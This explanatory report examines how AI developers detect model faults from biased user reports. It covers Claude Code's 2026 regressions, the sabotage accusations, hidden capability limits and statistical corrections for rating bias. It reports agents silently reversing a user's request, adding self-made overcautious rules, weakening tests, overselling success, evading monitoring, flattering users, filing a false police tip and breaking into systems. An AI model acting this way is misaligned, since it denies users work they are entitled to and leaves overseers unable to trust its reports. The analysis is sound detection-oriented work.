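At least one user had missed the notice. A programmer replied that the lower default had caused about a day of repair work, and that they had not had a terrible session since setting effort to the maximum. Switching the setting was a crude version of changing one component at a time, and anyone with a bad session could have tried it.

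#### What Anthropic found

Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Models affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March–7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Old thinking cleared after an hour's idleness, with a bug | 26 March–10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
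| New instruction to write less | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Coding quality fell |

The second change was meant to save users money when they came back to an old session. Claude Code was supposed to clear the old thinking once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. As a result, Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The repeated clearing also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored input, and Anthropic believes this is why other users complained that their usage limits ran out too fast.

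This makes it harder to group complaints by cause. Complaints about forgetfulness and complaints about usage limits probably had the same cause, while "Claude has got worse" covered three separate changes. The first two overlapped for about two weeks, and the third began only after the team had fixed both. Because each change affected different users at different times, together they looked like a vague, general decline.

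Anthropic's staff missed the bug in their own use partly because many of them were using builds for testing new features instead of the public version. An internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how Claude Code displayed thinking suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. The bug also occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an automated test that runs straight through would probably never pause that long. Once Anthropic was looking for the bug, it still needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

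The evaluations failed in a different way for each of the other two changes. They had shown that medium effort made Claude slightly less intelligent, but Anthropic decided the extra speed was worth it. Users disagreed, so Anthropic had misjudged what they wanted. The instruction to write less told Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the harm only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop.

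A drop that small is easy to miss. If it means the success rate fell from 70 to 67 percent, detecting it reliably would take about 3,800 independent tasks per version. Running the same tasks on both versions would reduce that number, but Anthropic also had to think of running that evaluation.

All three changes were in what Claude Code sent to the API. A deployer that calls the API directly chooses its own effort level, system prompt and rules for clearing thinking, so the refund agent would have behaved as before. But the changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, so the customer-service company might have had the same trouble if it had used that kit.

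Anthropic does not describe the /feedback reports and public examples that helped it find the causes. A full conversation sent with /feedback could show what Claude had decided earlier and then forgotten. A reproducible example would have been especially useful for the bug, because anyone who knew to leave a session idle could reliably produce a large effect. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public build and to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

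#### What the complaint got right

Laurenzo was right that Claude Code had become worse at long, complicated work, and right to suspect that it was thinking less. Two of Anthropic's three changes reduced the thinking available to the model. Users who suspected that the company had traded quality for efficiency were also partly right, since Anthropic lowered the default effort level to save time and tokens.

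If Cherny's account is correct, the complaint was wrong to tie the decline to the hidden text. Its evidence for rationing by server load was also weak. In the analysis, the median length of a signature varied across the hours of the day by a factor of 2.6 before the text disappeared and 8.8 afterwards. But the larger figure depends on the hour from 1 am, which had only 13 blocks of thinking. Without that hour and the one from 6 am, which had 50, the later factor is also 2.6.

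The programmer had written a script that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" and made Claude carry on. It fired 173 times between 8 and 25 March and never before that. This contrast is striking but hard to interpret, because the programmer had added each phrase after an incident in the bad period, and the analysis describes the script as unnecessary in the good one. The zero count for February may only mean that the script wasn't running then.

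Anthropic's explanation doesn't account for everything in the logs either. The number of files read per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. Adaptive thinking was introduced between those weeks and is a plausible cause, but so is a change in the programmer's work. The programmer ran one to three sessions at once in February and five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects. To separate these explanations, someone would have to rerun the same tasks with the old and new settings.

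Anthropic's early replies damaged users' trust. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users felt "gaslit", and several cancelled their subscriptions. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of coding tasks, compared with 51 percent for the older Opus 4.1. This is poor evidence of a decline, because telling those rates apart would take about 39,000 tasks per model.

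### The sabotage claims of November 2026

In late November 2026, users accused Claude of deliberate sabotage. On 24 November the AI developer Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models try "to sabotage the work at every stage" of machine-learning research. The post drew nearly 3 million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). Schirano had written instructions, called "DoNotSabotage", for passing Claude's work to models from OpenAI or Google.

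Three days later, a developer who posts as Astropulse compared two image models trained on his own work. He had built one with Claude and trained it for 24,000 steps, and the other with Google's Gemini Neon for 4,000. He then had Gemini Neon audit his other projects and reported that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched". He wrote that removing Claude's changes made his software run 1.6 times faster.

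Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper, made a similar accusation. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that he wanted filters for race and IQ. He wrote that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" and had deliberately spoiled a model for estimating IQ. In the records he posted, the agent appears to agree to add the race policy, then remove it without reporting the removal.

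#### Anthropic's answer

Edwin Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, replied on X on 27 November that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He said some of the reports looked like overcaution, in which Claude too rigidly follows rules it has made for itself during a long task. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) also reports Arbus as saying that the same thing happens outside machine learning and in Claude Opus 5.5, which did not have the training limits that Anthropic placed on Claude Fable 5.2. Arbus suggested asking Claude to list its self-made rules and delete the unnecessary ones. He also asked users for their session IDs so that Anthropic could look up individual cases.

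Overcaution fits the Keeper records fairly well, but it hardly excuses the behaviour. An agent that reverses its user's decision without saying so has failed badly, whether or not anyone trained it to do that, and whatever one thinks of sorting dates by race. If the agent had refused openly, Kozloski could have used another tool or written the code himself.

#### The hidden limits of June

Many users had good reason to doubt Anthropic's denial. When the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its system card described safeguards that made the model less effective at helping to develop advanced language models. They covered work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models, and unlike Anthropic's other safeguards, they "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*).

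According to the system card, Anthropic could limit the model by altering the user's prompt, using steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal calculations that shift its behaviour) or applying a small amount of extra training to part of the model. The user would then get a lower-quality answer that looked ordinary. A researcher who got one could spend days searching for a fault in their own code, with no reason to suspect the serving system.

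Furious researchers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reports that the company made the safeguards visible on 10 June and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". The limits stayed, but Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* explains that users would now learn that Claude had refused a request or passed it to a less capable model. Screenshots of the original system card were circulating again in November, although they described hidden safeguards that Anthropic had withdrawn five months earlier.

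Fable 5.2 has a different limit, which Anthropic disclosed when it released the model on 9 November. During training, the company held back the skills that could most directly speed up AI development. In areas like improving the architecture of language models, Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of Opus 5.5. Anthropic says that it did not limit ordinary machine-learning research or agentic coding, and that it does not alter these abilities while the model is in use. On a few topics, Fable 5.2 openly passes requests to Opus 5.

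A user can't easily tell where that boundary lies. KIberblick points out that Anthropic can't rule out effects on work that users consider ordinary machine learning. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that harmless work can trigger the visible refusals. Disappointing results on an unusual training project could therefore come from the disclosed limit rather than sabotage.

#### Too much initiative

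Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, offers another explanation. Users complain when an agent keeps asking questions, so developers train models to make decisions and carry on. Users who agree with those decisions think the agent is clever, but users who disagree see incompetence or sabotage, especially when the agent has produced more work than anyone can review.

Breunig ran into this while using Claude for unusual experiments. After an offhand remark or a question meant for later, Claude would change many variables in the next run without mentioning it, and Breunig had to find the changes and repeat the run. Written instructions to change only one variable at a time largely solved the problem. Breunig had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models, which counts against the idea that Anthropic had singled out machine-learning researchers.

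Breunig also suspects that developers have trouble noticing this in their own use, because their engineers help decide what a model does by default and so need to spell out less. If so, deployers with unusual projects will see failures that a developer's staff do not, as users with idle sessions did in the spring.

#### Confessions and audits

Schirano wrote that Claude would admit to "a mistake" but give no explanation. Such an admission is very weak evidence of sabotage, because, as Breunig notes, a model will usually apologise when accused, even if it made a good choice. Suppose a model confesses 95 percent of the time when it has done what the user alleges and 90 percent of the time when it has not. Someone who thought sabotage was 10 percent likely before the confession should then think it about 10.5 percent likely.

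Asking the model can still help with diagnosis. The model may point to an instruction hundreds of lines back, which the user can then read and test without having to believe the model's account of itself.

An audit by a rival model can find real faults. If Astropulse's software ran 1.6 times faster without Claude's changes, those changes probably did slow it down. But programmers and coding agents often write slow code without meaning to. An auditor told to look for sabotage can explain every inefficiency it finds as sabotage, and it can't see intent in the finished code. A fairer audit would mix projects by Claude, by other agents and by people, remove the names, and ask only for a list of faults. If the auditor found twice as many serious faults in Claude's work, that would be worth investigating.

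The comparison of the two image models has a similar weakness. Training for fewer steps can produce a better model if the settings or the data are better, and Astropulse compared only one model from each agent. He would have to run each agent several times on the same brief to learn whether Claude was consistently worse.

#### What full transcripts would add

Breunig had seen only screenshots and second-hand accounts, not full transcripts or experiments that others could repeat. Although its explanation was partly wrong, the spring complaint described thousands of sessions in enough detail for others to test its claims.

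Full transcripts would show what Kozloski had asked for, when the agent made its rule, whether another instruction conflicted with the request, and what the agent said afterwards. Developers could often use them to tell whether the agent was overcautious or had misunderstood a remark. The model's visible reasoning would help too, though it can't prove a motive. In older Anthropic tests quoted in the discussion under Cherny's reply, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time on average.

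A transcript would not reveal an intervention like the one in June, because steering vectors leave no text behind. A deployer could look for one by giving the model the same coding task many times, saying in half the runs that the code is for a rival language model and in the other half that it is for something harmless. The deployer would then set aside any open refusals and compare the success rates in the remaining runs. If the rate fell from 80 to 60 percent when the code was said to be for a rival, about 80 runs with each description would probably be enough to detect the drop. This would be much better evidence than a confession from the model, but it would not show whether training or the serving system was responsible.

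## Which behaviours get reported

A developer can diagnose only the complaints it receives, and these are a poor sample of what its models do. Customers are far more likely to report a fault that stops their software than one they never see. This creates selection bias, because the reported cases differ systematically from the unreported ones.

### A simple model of reporting

After a fault occurs, someone has to notice it, blame the model for it and send a report. On average, the developer can expect this many reports:

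reports = occurrences × chance of noticing × chance of blaming the model × chance of sending

Each chance applies only to cases that passed the previous step, which matters because people who notice a subtle fault are not typical users. A programmer who reads every line an agent changes is probably also quicker to blame the agent for a fault and more willing to report it.

In one month, a hypothetical coding agent makes 10,000 malformed tool calls (requests that the software around it can't read). It also quietly weakens software tests 20,000 times, for instance by deleting a check that its own code would fail.

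| | Malformed tool calls | Weakened tests |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance that someone notices | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Chance that they blame the model | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Chance that they send a report | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Expected reports | 225 | 6 |

The agent weakens tests twice as often as it makes malformed tool calls, but the developer gets 37.5 times as many reports about the malformed calls. A malformed call is therefore 75 times as likely as a weakened test to lead to a report, mostly because it is 45 times as likely to be noticed.

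A better feedback form would therefore do little to correct the developer's view of how common each behaviour is. If it doubled the chance that a noticed problem gets reported, the developer would receive 450 reports of the other behaviour and 12 of weakened tests, so weakened tests would look just as rare. Showing users every change an agent makes to a test would help more. If that raised the chance of noticing a weakened test from 2 to 20 percent, the developer could expect 60 reports instead of 6.

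Agents weaken tests in practice, though it is unclear how often. *Introducing Consort* (2026), which presents a framework for controlling coding agents, cites evidence that they disable or delete tests to make the rest pass. Agents also rely heavily on mocks, simulated stand-ins for real components, which can let a test pass without checking the components themselves. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), agents added mocks in 36 percent of the test changes they saved, compared with 26 percent for people. Many mocks are legitimate, so these figures don't measure how often agents weaken tests.

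There is also evidence that outright dishonesty is rare. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and coding tool on small jobs with a tempting shortcut. Most had no run, out of 12, in which the agent both took the shortcut and reported the job as done. But an agent that did this in 5 percent of runs would still have a 54 percent chance of never doing it in 12.

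### Noticing the fault

An agent's bad business decisions usually don't produce error messages the way malformed tool calls do. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that wrote code to operate a company's business software. Mistakes in the code, such as wrong field names, raised errors that the agent could see and correct. The software also rejected obviously invalid entries, but it accepted poor choices and breaches of policy. In one case the agent decided, with no evidence, that damaged LED boards had to go in the fridge, and its code ran without errors. The agent almost always reported success, and the researchers found its failures only by checking the outcomes separately.

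The refund agent's false message produces no error either, so somebody has to check to find the mistake. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, studied almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source programmers had agreed to share, and concluded that users typically catch errors only by inspecting the agent's output. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which the agent had changed the code but wrongly said that the change solved the problem, and the user found out only by checking.

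Users can miss an agent's faults when the task looks finished. In the tests for *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents changed code they had no reason to touch in up to 59.33 percent of cases, and altered surrounding code they should have preserved in up to 21.5 percent, while still appearing to complete the work. A user who checked only whether the program ran would have missed these changes. The agent is unlikely to point out its own errors either. *FeatureArc* (2026), which has agents build a program in stages, found that they overlooked earlier errors in 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failure.

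A user's expertise limits which problems they can find by checking. Baumann and colleagues call a session "vibe coding" if the agent writes more than 99 percent of the code that the user saves. Such sessions rose from under 20 percent of the total to over half within eight months. They introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as sessions in which people wrote all the code. Vibe coders objected to the agent's work about as often as other users did. But a user who can't read code can object only to what the program visibly does, which rarely reveals a security flaw.

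### Blaming the model

An engineer who has found a wrong answer must decide whether the model, the prompt or a tool caused it. There seem to be no published figures on how often deployers blame their own prompts, but there is good reason to expect it, since they wrote the prompt and can change it but can't see inside the model. If adding a line to the prompt stops the false refund messages, the engineer will probably conclude that her old prompt was at fault, even if the new line only compensates for a tendency in the model that affects every other deployer.

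Deployers who blame their own software are often right. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* found that the same models behaved very differently in different agent frameworks, and it attributes much of the misbehaviour to the design of the agent and its tools.

Asking the agent may add to the confusion. In *FeatureArc*, agents ended 367 stages with their own tests failing, and in 321 of them (87.5 percent) they said the failure was unrelated to their work or already existed. Some of these explanations may have been correct, since nearly half of the comparable stages that ended this way still passed the researchers' hidden tests. But a programmer who accepts such an explanation has no reason to report the agent.

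Users can also blame the model too readily, as some may have done in the sabotage dispute of November 2026. The formula counts only genuine faults, so its total does not include mistaken reports.

### Writing to the developer

Users of coding agents often complain, but mostly to the agents. Baumann and colleagues found that users in Claude Code sessions interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50.2 percent of prompts. A user can type "no, run the tests first" in seconds, and once the agent has run them, the user has little reason to tell Anthropic as well.

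Users sometimes fix a failure themselves instead of explaining it to the agent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions. Programmers took over the work in 13.33 percent of episodes in which the agent had done more than they asked, the highest rate for any kind of failure. The study suggests that clicking "undo" is easier than explaining what to reverse. Most episodes wasted users' effort and reduced their trust rather than doing damage, according to a summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026). Few people write to a company because they lost ten minutes.

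Reporting is easier when a developer asks for less detail, but the developer then learns less. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, points out that scores and ratings are easy to collect but can't describe what went wrong. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) notes that people who click thumbs up or down are mostly very satisfied or very dissatisfied. A mild fault may therefore get hardly any ratings.

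Confidentiality affects which reports developers receive, as well as how many. A hobbyist can post a whole transcript but a hospital usually can't, so the transcripts that reach developers probably come disproportionately from low-stakes work.

Companies may leave some of the worst cases unreported to protect their reputation. A company that sells refund agents might not want to put in writing that its product misled customers, especially if one of them could sue. But it also has a stronger reason to report a serious fault than a minor one, because it wants the fault fixed.

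A deployer may also worry about what else a transcript will show the developer, such as a request that breaks the developer's usage policies, which could put the deployer's account at risk. There is little public evidence on how often such worries stop companies from reporting.

Finally, people write more willingly if they expect an answer, and few reports on the public trackers visibly get one.

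### Exit, voice and the quiet patch

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways customers respond when a product gets worse. They can stop buying it, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. A company that loses customers learns that something is wrong, but it may not learn what unless customers complain.

Many deployers can easily switch to another model. A company that reaches models through an intermediary such as OpenRouter can do so by changing the model's name in its settings and running a few tests. The original model's developer sees a small drop in traffic, which could equally be due to price, speed or a customer going out of business.

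Hirschman also argued that the customers who care most about quality may leave first, so the company loses its best critics. Among deployers, these are probably the ones that run their own tests. They have the evidence for a good report, but they also know which rival model does better. Deployers with long contracts, or with a harness they have spent months tuning to one model, find it harder to leave and so have more reason to complain.

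Something similar can happen among end users. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Societal Biases in Language Generation* that people who can't get what they need from a chatbot or translation system are less likely to keep using it. The developer then gets less feedback from the people the system serves worst, and the gap in quality between them and other users may widen.

The refund engineer would most likely patch her prompt or harness rather than leave or complain. Anthropic's own engineers have done the same. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks too early when it sensed that it was nearing the limit on how much text it could handle, so the engineers added resets to the harness. An outside company could have made the same change without telling anyone.

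Developers are less likely to notice when a deployer patches its own software to work around a fault than when it switches models, because a deployer that patches keeps paying. Suppose 100 deployers blame a model for the same fault. If 60 patch their software, 20 switch models, 15 put up with the fault and 5 report it to the developer, the chance of sending a report is 0.05, as in the example above. The developer might notice the 20 departures, but it has no sign of the 60 patches. The fault also stops appearing in those 60 companies' logs, so they can't supply fresh examples later.

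### Who reports

Heavy users supply a large share of reports. On OpenAI's forum, 75 people wrote roughly 15 percent of the posts. Heavy users run into more faults than other users and know where to report them, but like the "power users" Google recruits, they may work around the faults that trouble beginners.

Programmers are well placed to report model behaviour because their coding tools have feedback commands and they are used to keeping logs and filing bugs. A travel agent whose booking assistant invents a train time is less likely to know what a request ID is. A developer that judged its models only by detailed reports would therefore learn far more about their behaviour in coding than in uses such as travel booking.

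Language also affects which behaviours get reported. Anyone can send corrections to Google Translate, but Sheng and colleagues argue that if most contributions concern widely used languages, the improvements will too. They didn't measure this, and models have improved greatly since 2021. But deployers have another problem, because their staff can check only the conversations they can read. If the customer-service company's engineers read English and German, they could easily miss an error that the refund agent makes only in Hungarian.

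Governments can collect some of the missing feedback themselves. The French government runs an online arena, described in *compar:IA* (2026), to gather French-language prompts and people's preferences between models' answers. The arena reaches people whom an English-language forum would miss, but voters may still favour answers that are longer, sound more confident or use more emojis, even when the information is no better.

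Large customers can report faults more easily because they can call an account manager. Suppose a large customer has a 50 percent chance of mentioning a fault to its account manager, while a small shop has a 0.1 percent chance of filling in a form. A fault that affects 500 small shops then produces, on average, the same number of reports as a fault that affects one large customer.

### Publicity and new releases

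Reports can multiply even if a model's behaviour doesn't change. Suppose a coding agent weakens 20,000 tests a month, and a widely read post describes how coding agents do this. More users then check their tests, so the chance that a user notices a weakened test rises from 0.02 to 0.04. The chance that a user who notices blames the model rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and the chance that a user who blames the model sends a report rises from 0.05 to 0.15. The developer can now expect 72 reports a month instead of 6. If it released an update in the same week as the post, the update will appear to be the cause.

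Publicity can also lead companies to search their own records. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during testing. Anthropic found that three of its models had compromised systems belonging to three organisations. These were test runs rather than customers' reports, but the pattern is similar, in that someone else's disclosure prompted a search that found incidents that had already happened.

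New releases have a similar effect. Customers watch a new model closely, and if they pay less attention after a month, reports will fall even if nobody has fixed anything. A release may also change who uses the product and who rates it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude app had rated, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The share of such conversations rose over the year to late 2025, with a sharp increase around June, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers could not tell whether the share rose because the models had changed, because users had become more open about their troubles, or because different people were giving ratings.

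They also suggest that the mix of complaints may shift as models improve. For example, suppose users rate 900 conversations because of basic mistakes and 100 because of bad personal advice. If a better model cuts the ratings for basic mistakes to 300, bad advice rises from 10 to 25 percent of the ratings, even though it is no more common.

### Five kinds of behaviour

The table compares five kinds of behaviour at each step. The entries are judgements, since nobody has measured these chances across deployers.

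| Behaviour | Example | Noticing | Blaming the model | Sending a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that cost the deployer money | Malformed tool calls stop a booking system | Very likely | Fairly likely | Likely, unless a patch is quick |
| Irritating style | Every answer uses the same tired metaphor | Very likely | Very likely | Unlikely for each user, but many are affected |
| Behaviour that pleases the user | The model praises a poor business plan | Unlikely | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
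| Harm to third parties | An agent sends the police false information | Unlikely for the deployer | Unlikely, as the victim may not know that a model was involved | Unlikely, as the victim has no transcript |
| Behaviour the model conceals | An agent weakens a test and reports that it passed | Very unlikely | Fairly likely once someone finds it | Fairly likely once someone finds it |

A behaviour can move between rows. The false refund message pleases the customer at first, but when the money doesn't arrive, the company has to handle a phone call and loses some goodwill.

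Alignment researchers have the most reason to care about the last three rows, because they want to know whether a model does what people intend even when those people can't check its work. A model that flatters its user, harms outsiders or hides what it has done can satisfy everyone in a position to complain, and those people either can't check its work or don't want to. A malformed tool call, by contrast, is mostly a failure of skill, and the developer has a strong reason to fix it because deployers complain and cancel contracts.

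#### Behaviour that pleases

*Who's in Charge?* found that thumbs-up made up a higher share of users' ratings for potentially distorting conversations than for conversations in general, for every type of distortion studied. Some users acted on false beliefs that Claude had encouraged, and most of these expressed continued belief rather than regret, so they had no complaint to make. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and some immediately regretted it. People can therefore recognise some harmful help, but usually after they have rated it.

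These were consumers discussing their own lives, so the results apply only partly to API customers. A deployer may notice its agent flattering people if the flattery leads to refunds or cancelled orders. Still, OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that approving ratings can outweigh a few people's unease.

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* describes a test in which a simulated user insisted on something that the project's own documentation contradicted. In all six replies, Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction. Claude Code and several other configurations never did this. Even a professional programmer who got such agreement would probably count the session as a success.

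#### Harm to outsiders

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

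This happened in Anthropic's own testing, so the company had the transcripts and could search them. If a deployer's agent had sent the tip, only the police would have seen a sign of a problem, and the transcripts that explained it would have been with the deployer. The police wouldn't have known that a model wrote the tip, so they would have had no reason to contact its developer.

An outsider can remain unaware of what a model did even if the model deceives no one. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins, and it says Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in any of them.

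#### Concealment

Reports about concealment are also biased: users mostly report the clumsy cases, because nobody notices when a model hides its actions well. A developer that relied on these reports would underestimate how well its models hide things.

Researchers can find some of the missing cases by reading transcripts. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis of their sessions in which Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies AI systems, found agents overselling their success in 1.8 percent of sessions and severe attempts to evade monitoring in 1.9 percent. At that rate, a developer with a million such sessions would have about 18,000 cases of overselling. Transcripts can't reveal every case, because an agent with information about what its reader will see may leave out the incriminating step.

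### Failures that no test anticipated

Despite these biases, users do find problems that developers had not thought to test for. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins in the model's answers asked the company to include the word "goblin" in the check. Its use had risen by 175 percent, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), yet no evaluation or training measure had flagged the increase.

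After users and staff noticed still more goblins in GPT-5.4, OpenAI traced them to the training for "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. One reward signal favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, and the habit had spread to answers without that personality. A complaint about irritating style thus led to a finding of interest to alignment researchers, that a reward for one setting had changed the model's behaviour in others. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress goblins in Codex.

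Those complaints came from ChatGPT users and OpenAI's staff, but deployers make similar discoveries. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cognition, which builds the coding agent Devin, has seen models do very well on a benchmark and then perform badly when its engineers tried to use them. The article is promotional and gives no details of the failures. The claim is believable, though, because a company that runs a model on its customers' code will try things that no benchmark includes. In much the same way, the Claude Code users who left sessions idle in spring 2026 found a bug that Anthropic's tests had missed.

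Automated judges can't fully replace this kind of feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took complaints from real conversations and had two models revise the answers, both with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing it raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 percent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 percent for the smaller one. They then had a strong model compare the pairs of revisions in which only the one informed by the complaint had fixed the problem. It chose that revision in 34 percent of the larger model's pairs and 54 percent of the smaller model's.

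The percentages from real conversations are approximate, because the researchers used another model to judge whether each problem was fixed, and its ratings matched those of human checkers only weakly. Agreement was much better in a second experiment, in which the researchers planted the errors themselves, and complaints helped there too. Even so, many complaints are of no general use. The researchers kept only the 47.9 percent of real complaints that a model rated as relevant to anyone asking the same question. The rest included personal preferences, such as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan.

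One clear transcript of a weakened test is enough to show a developer that the fault exists and to start a search. In the invented example, the developer gets about six reports a month. But if the agent weakened 2,000 tests instead of 20,000, the expected number would fall to 0.6, and the chance of getting none in a given month would be 55 percent.

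## Estimating how common a behaviour is from biased reports

A developer that knows its reports are biased can try to correct for the bias. The methods range from a short formula for thumbs ratings to techniques that drug regulators have used for decades. Each depends on an assumption that the developer can't confirm from the reports alone.

### What a share of thumbs-up can mean

Suppose a proportion *q* of an agent's answers satisfy the people who receive them, and dissatisfied people are *k* times as likely as satisfied ones to click a rating button. The share of ratings that are positive is then:

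positive share = *q* / (*q* + *k*(1 − *q*))

If 83 percent of answers are good and *k* is 9.5, the share is 0.83 / (0.83 + 9.5 × 0.17), or about 34 percent. But an agent that satisfies only 34 percent of people gets the same share if everyone is equally likely to respond. Many other combinations fit too:

| Response rate of dissatisfied people, relative to satisfied ones | True quality that produces 34 percent positive ratings |
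|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 9.5 | 83% |
| 20 | 91% |

Collecting more ratings makes the 34 percent more precise but doesn't remove its bias. Counting the unrated chats doesn't show whether the agent is good either. Suppose 10,000 chats produce 170 thumbs-up and 330 thumbs-down. Satisfied and dissatisfied customers may have responded at the same 5 percent rate, in which case the agent is poor. But if 2 percent of satisfied customers and 19 percent of dissatisfied ones responded, the agent is good.

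A gap this large may have occurred in practice. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* cites a commercial system with 34 percent positive ratings and a "recovered true quality" of 83 percent. The case comes from *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), and Morandi co-wrote both works. The word "recovered" suggests the 83 percent is a corrected estimate, so it is weak evidence that such corrections work.

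### Correcting ratings with outside knowledge

In the newer study, from May 2026, Andrea Morandi and Mahesh Viswanathan of Cisco tested a correction on data where they knew the right answer. Their software sorts chats into topics by meaning, then weights each topic by its share of the traffic instead of its share of the ratings.

Suppose a shop's agent handles 8,000 chats about deliveries, 90 percent of them well, and 2,000 about refunds, 40 percent of them well. If 1 percent of delivery customers and 10 percent of refund customers leave a rating, the shop gets 80 ratings about deliveries, 72 of them positive, and 200 about refunds, 80 of them positive. Overall, 152 of the 280 ratings are positive, or 54 percent. Weighting each topic's positive rate by its share of chats gives 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40, or 80 percent, which is the true share of chats the agent handled well.

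Reweighting works here because satisfied and dissatisfied customers within each topic are equally likely to respond. If dissatisfied refund customers respond more often than satisfied ones, the 40 percent for refunds will be too low, and reweighting the topics can't fix it. The researchers have only two counts for each topic (ratings and positive ratings), which aren't enough to work out three unknowns, the quality of the answers and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied customers.

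They therefore use a hierarchical model, which fits all the topics together so that the estimate for a topic with few ratings also uses data from the others. In their most successful version, they start with the rough assumption that satisfied people rate about 7 percent of answers and dissatisfied people rate answers about 2.5 times as often, with wide margins around both figures. They make no such assumption about quality.

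For the test, the researchers took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored each answer from 1 to 10. They counted a score of 7 or more as good. The sorting step found 18 topics but could not place 49 percent of the answers, which the researchers dropped. Of the remaining 10,232 answers, 62.5 percent were good. They hid the scores and simulated users who rated some of the answers, with dissatisfied users responding more often by a ratio that varied from topic to topic up to a set maximum. The table gives the error of each estimate in percentage points:

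| Maximum ratio | Plain average | Basic model, which reweights by topic | Model with outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

The model with outside knowledge was off by 4 to 13 points. The plain average was off by 25 to 43 points according to the study's abstract, but the full results include errors as low as 2.5 points. At a maximum ratio of 10, the four versions without outside knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points, some too high and others too low. The version that assumed the same response rates for every topic estimated quality at 85 percent, well above the true value.

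The researchers then repeated the simulation 50 times at that ratio. The informed model's 95 percent interval contained the true value every time, but was typically 40 points wide. The basic model's interval was typically only 6 points wide and never contained the true value, so a developer using that model would have had a precise figure and no indication that it was wrong.

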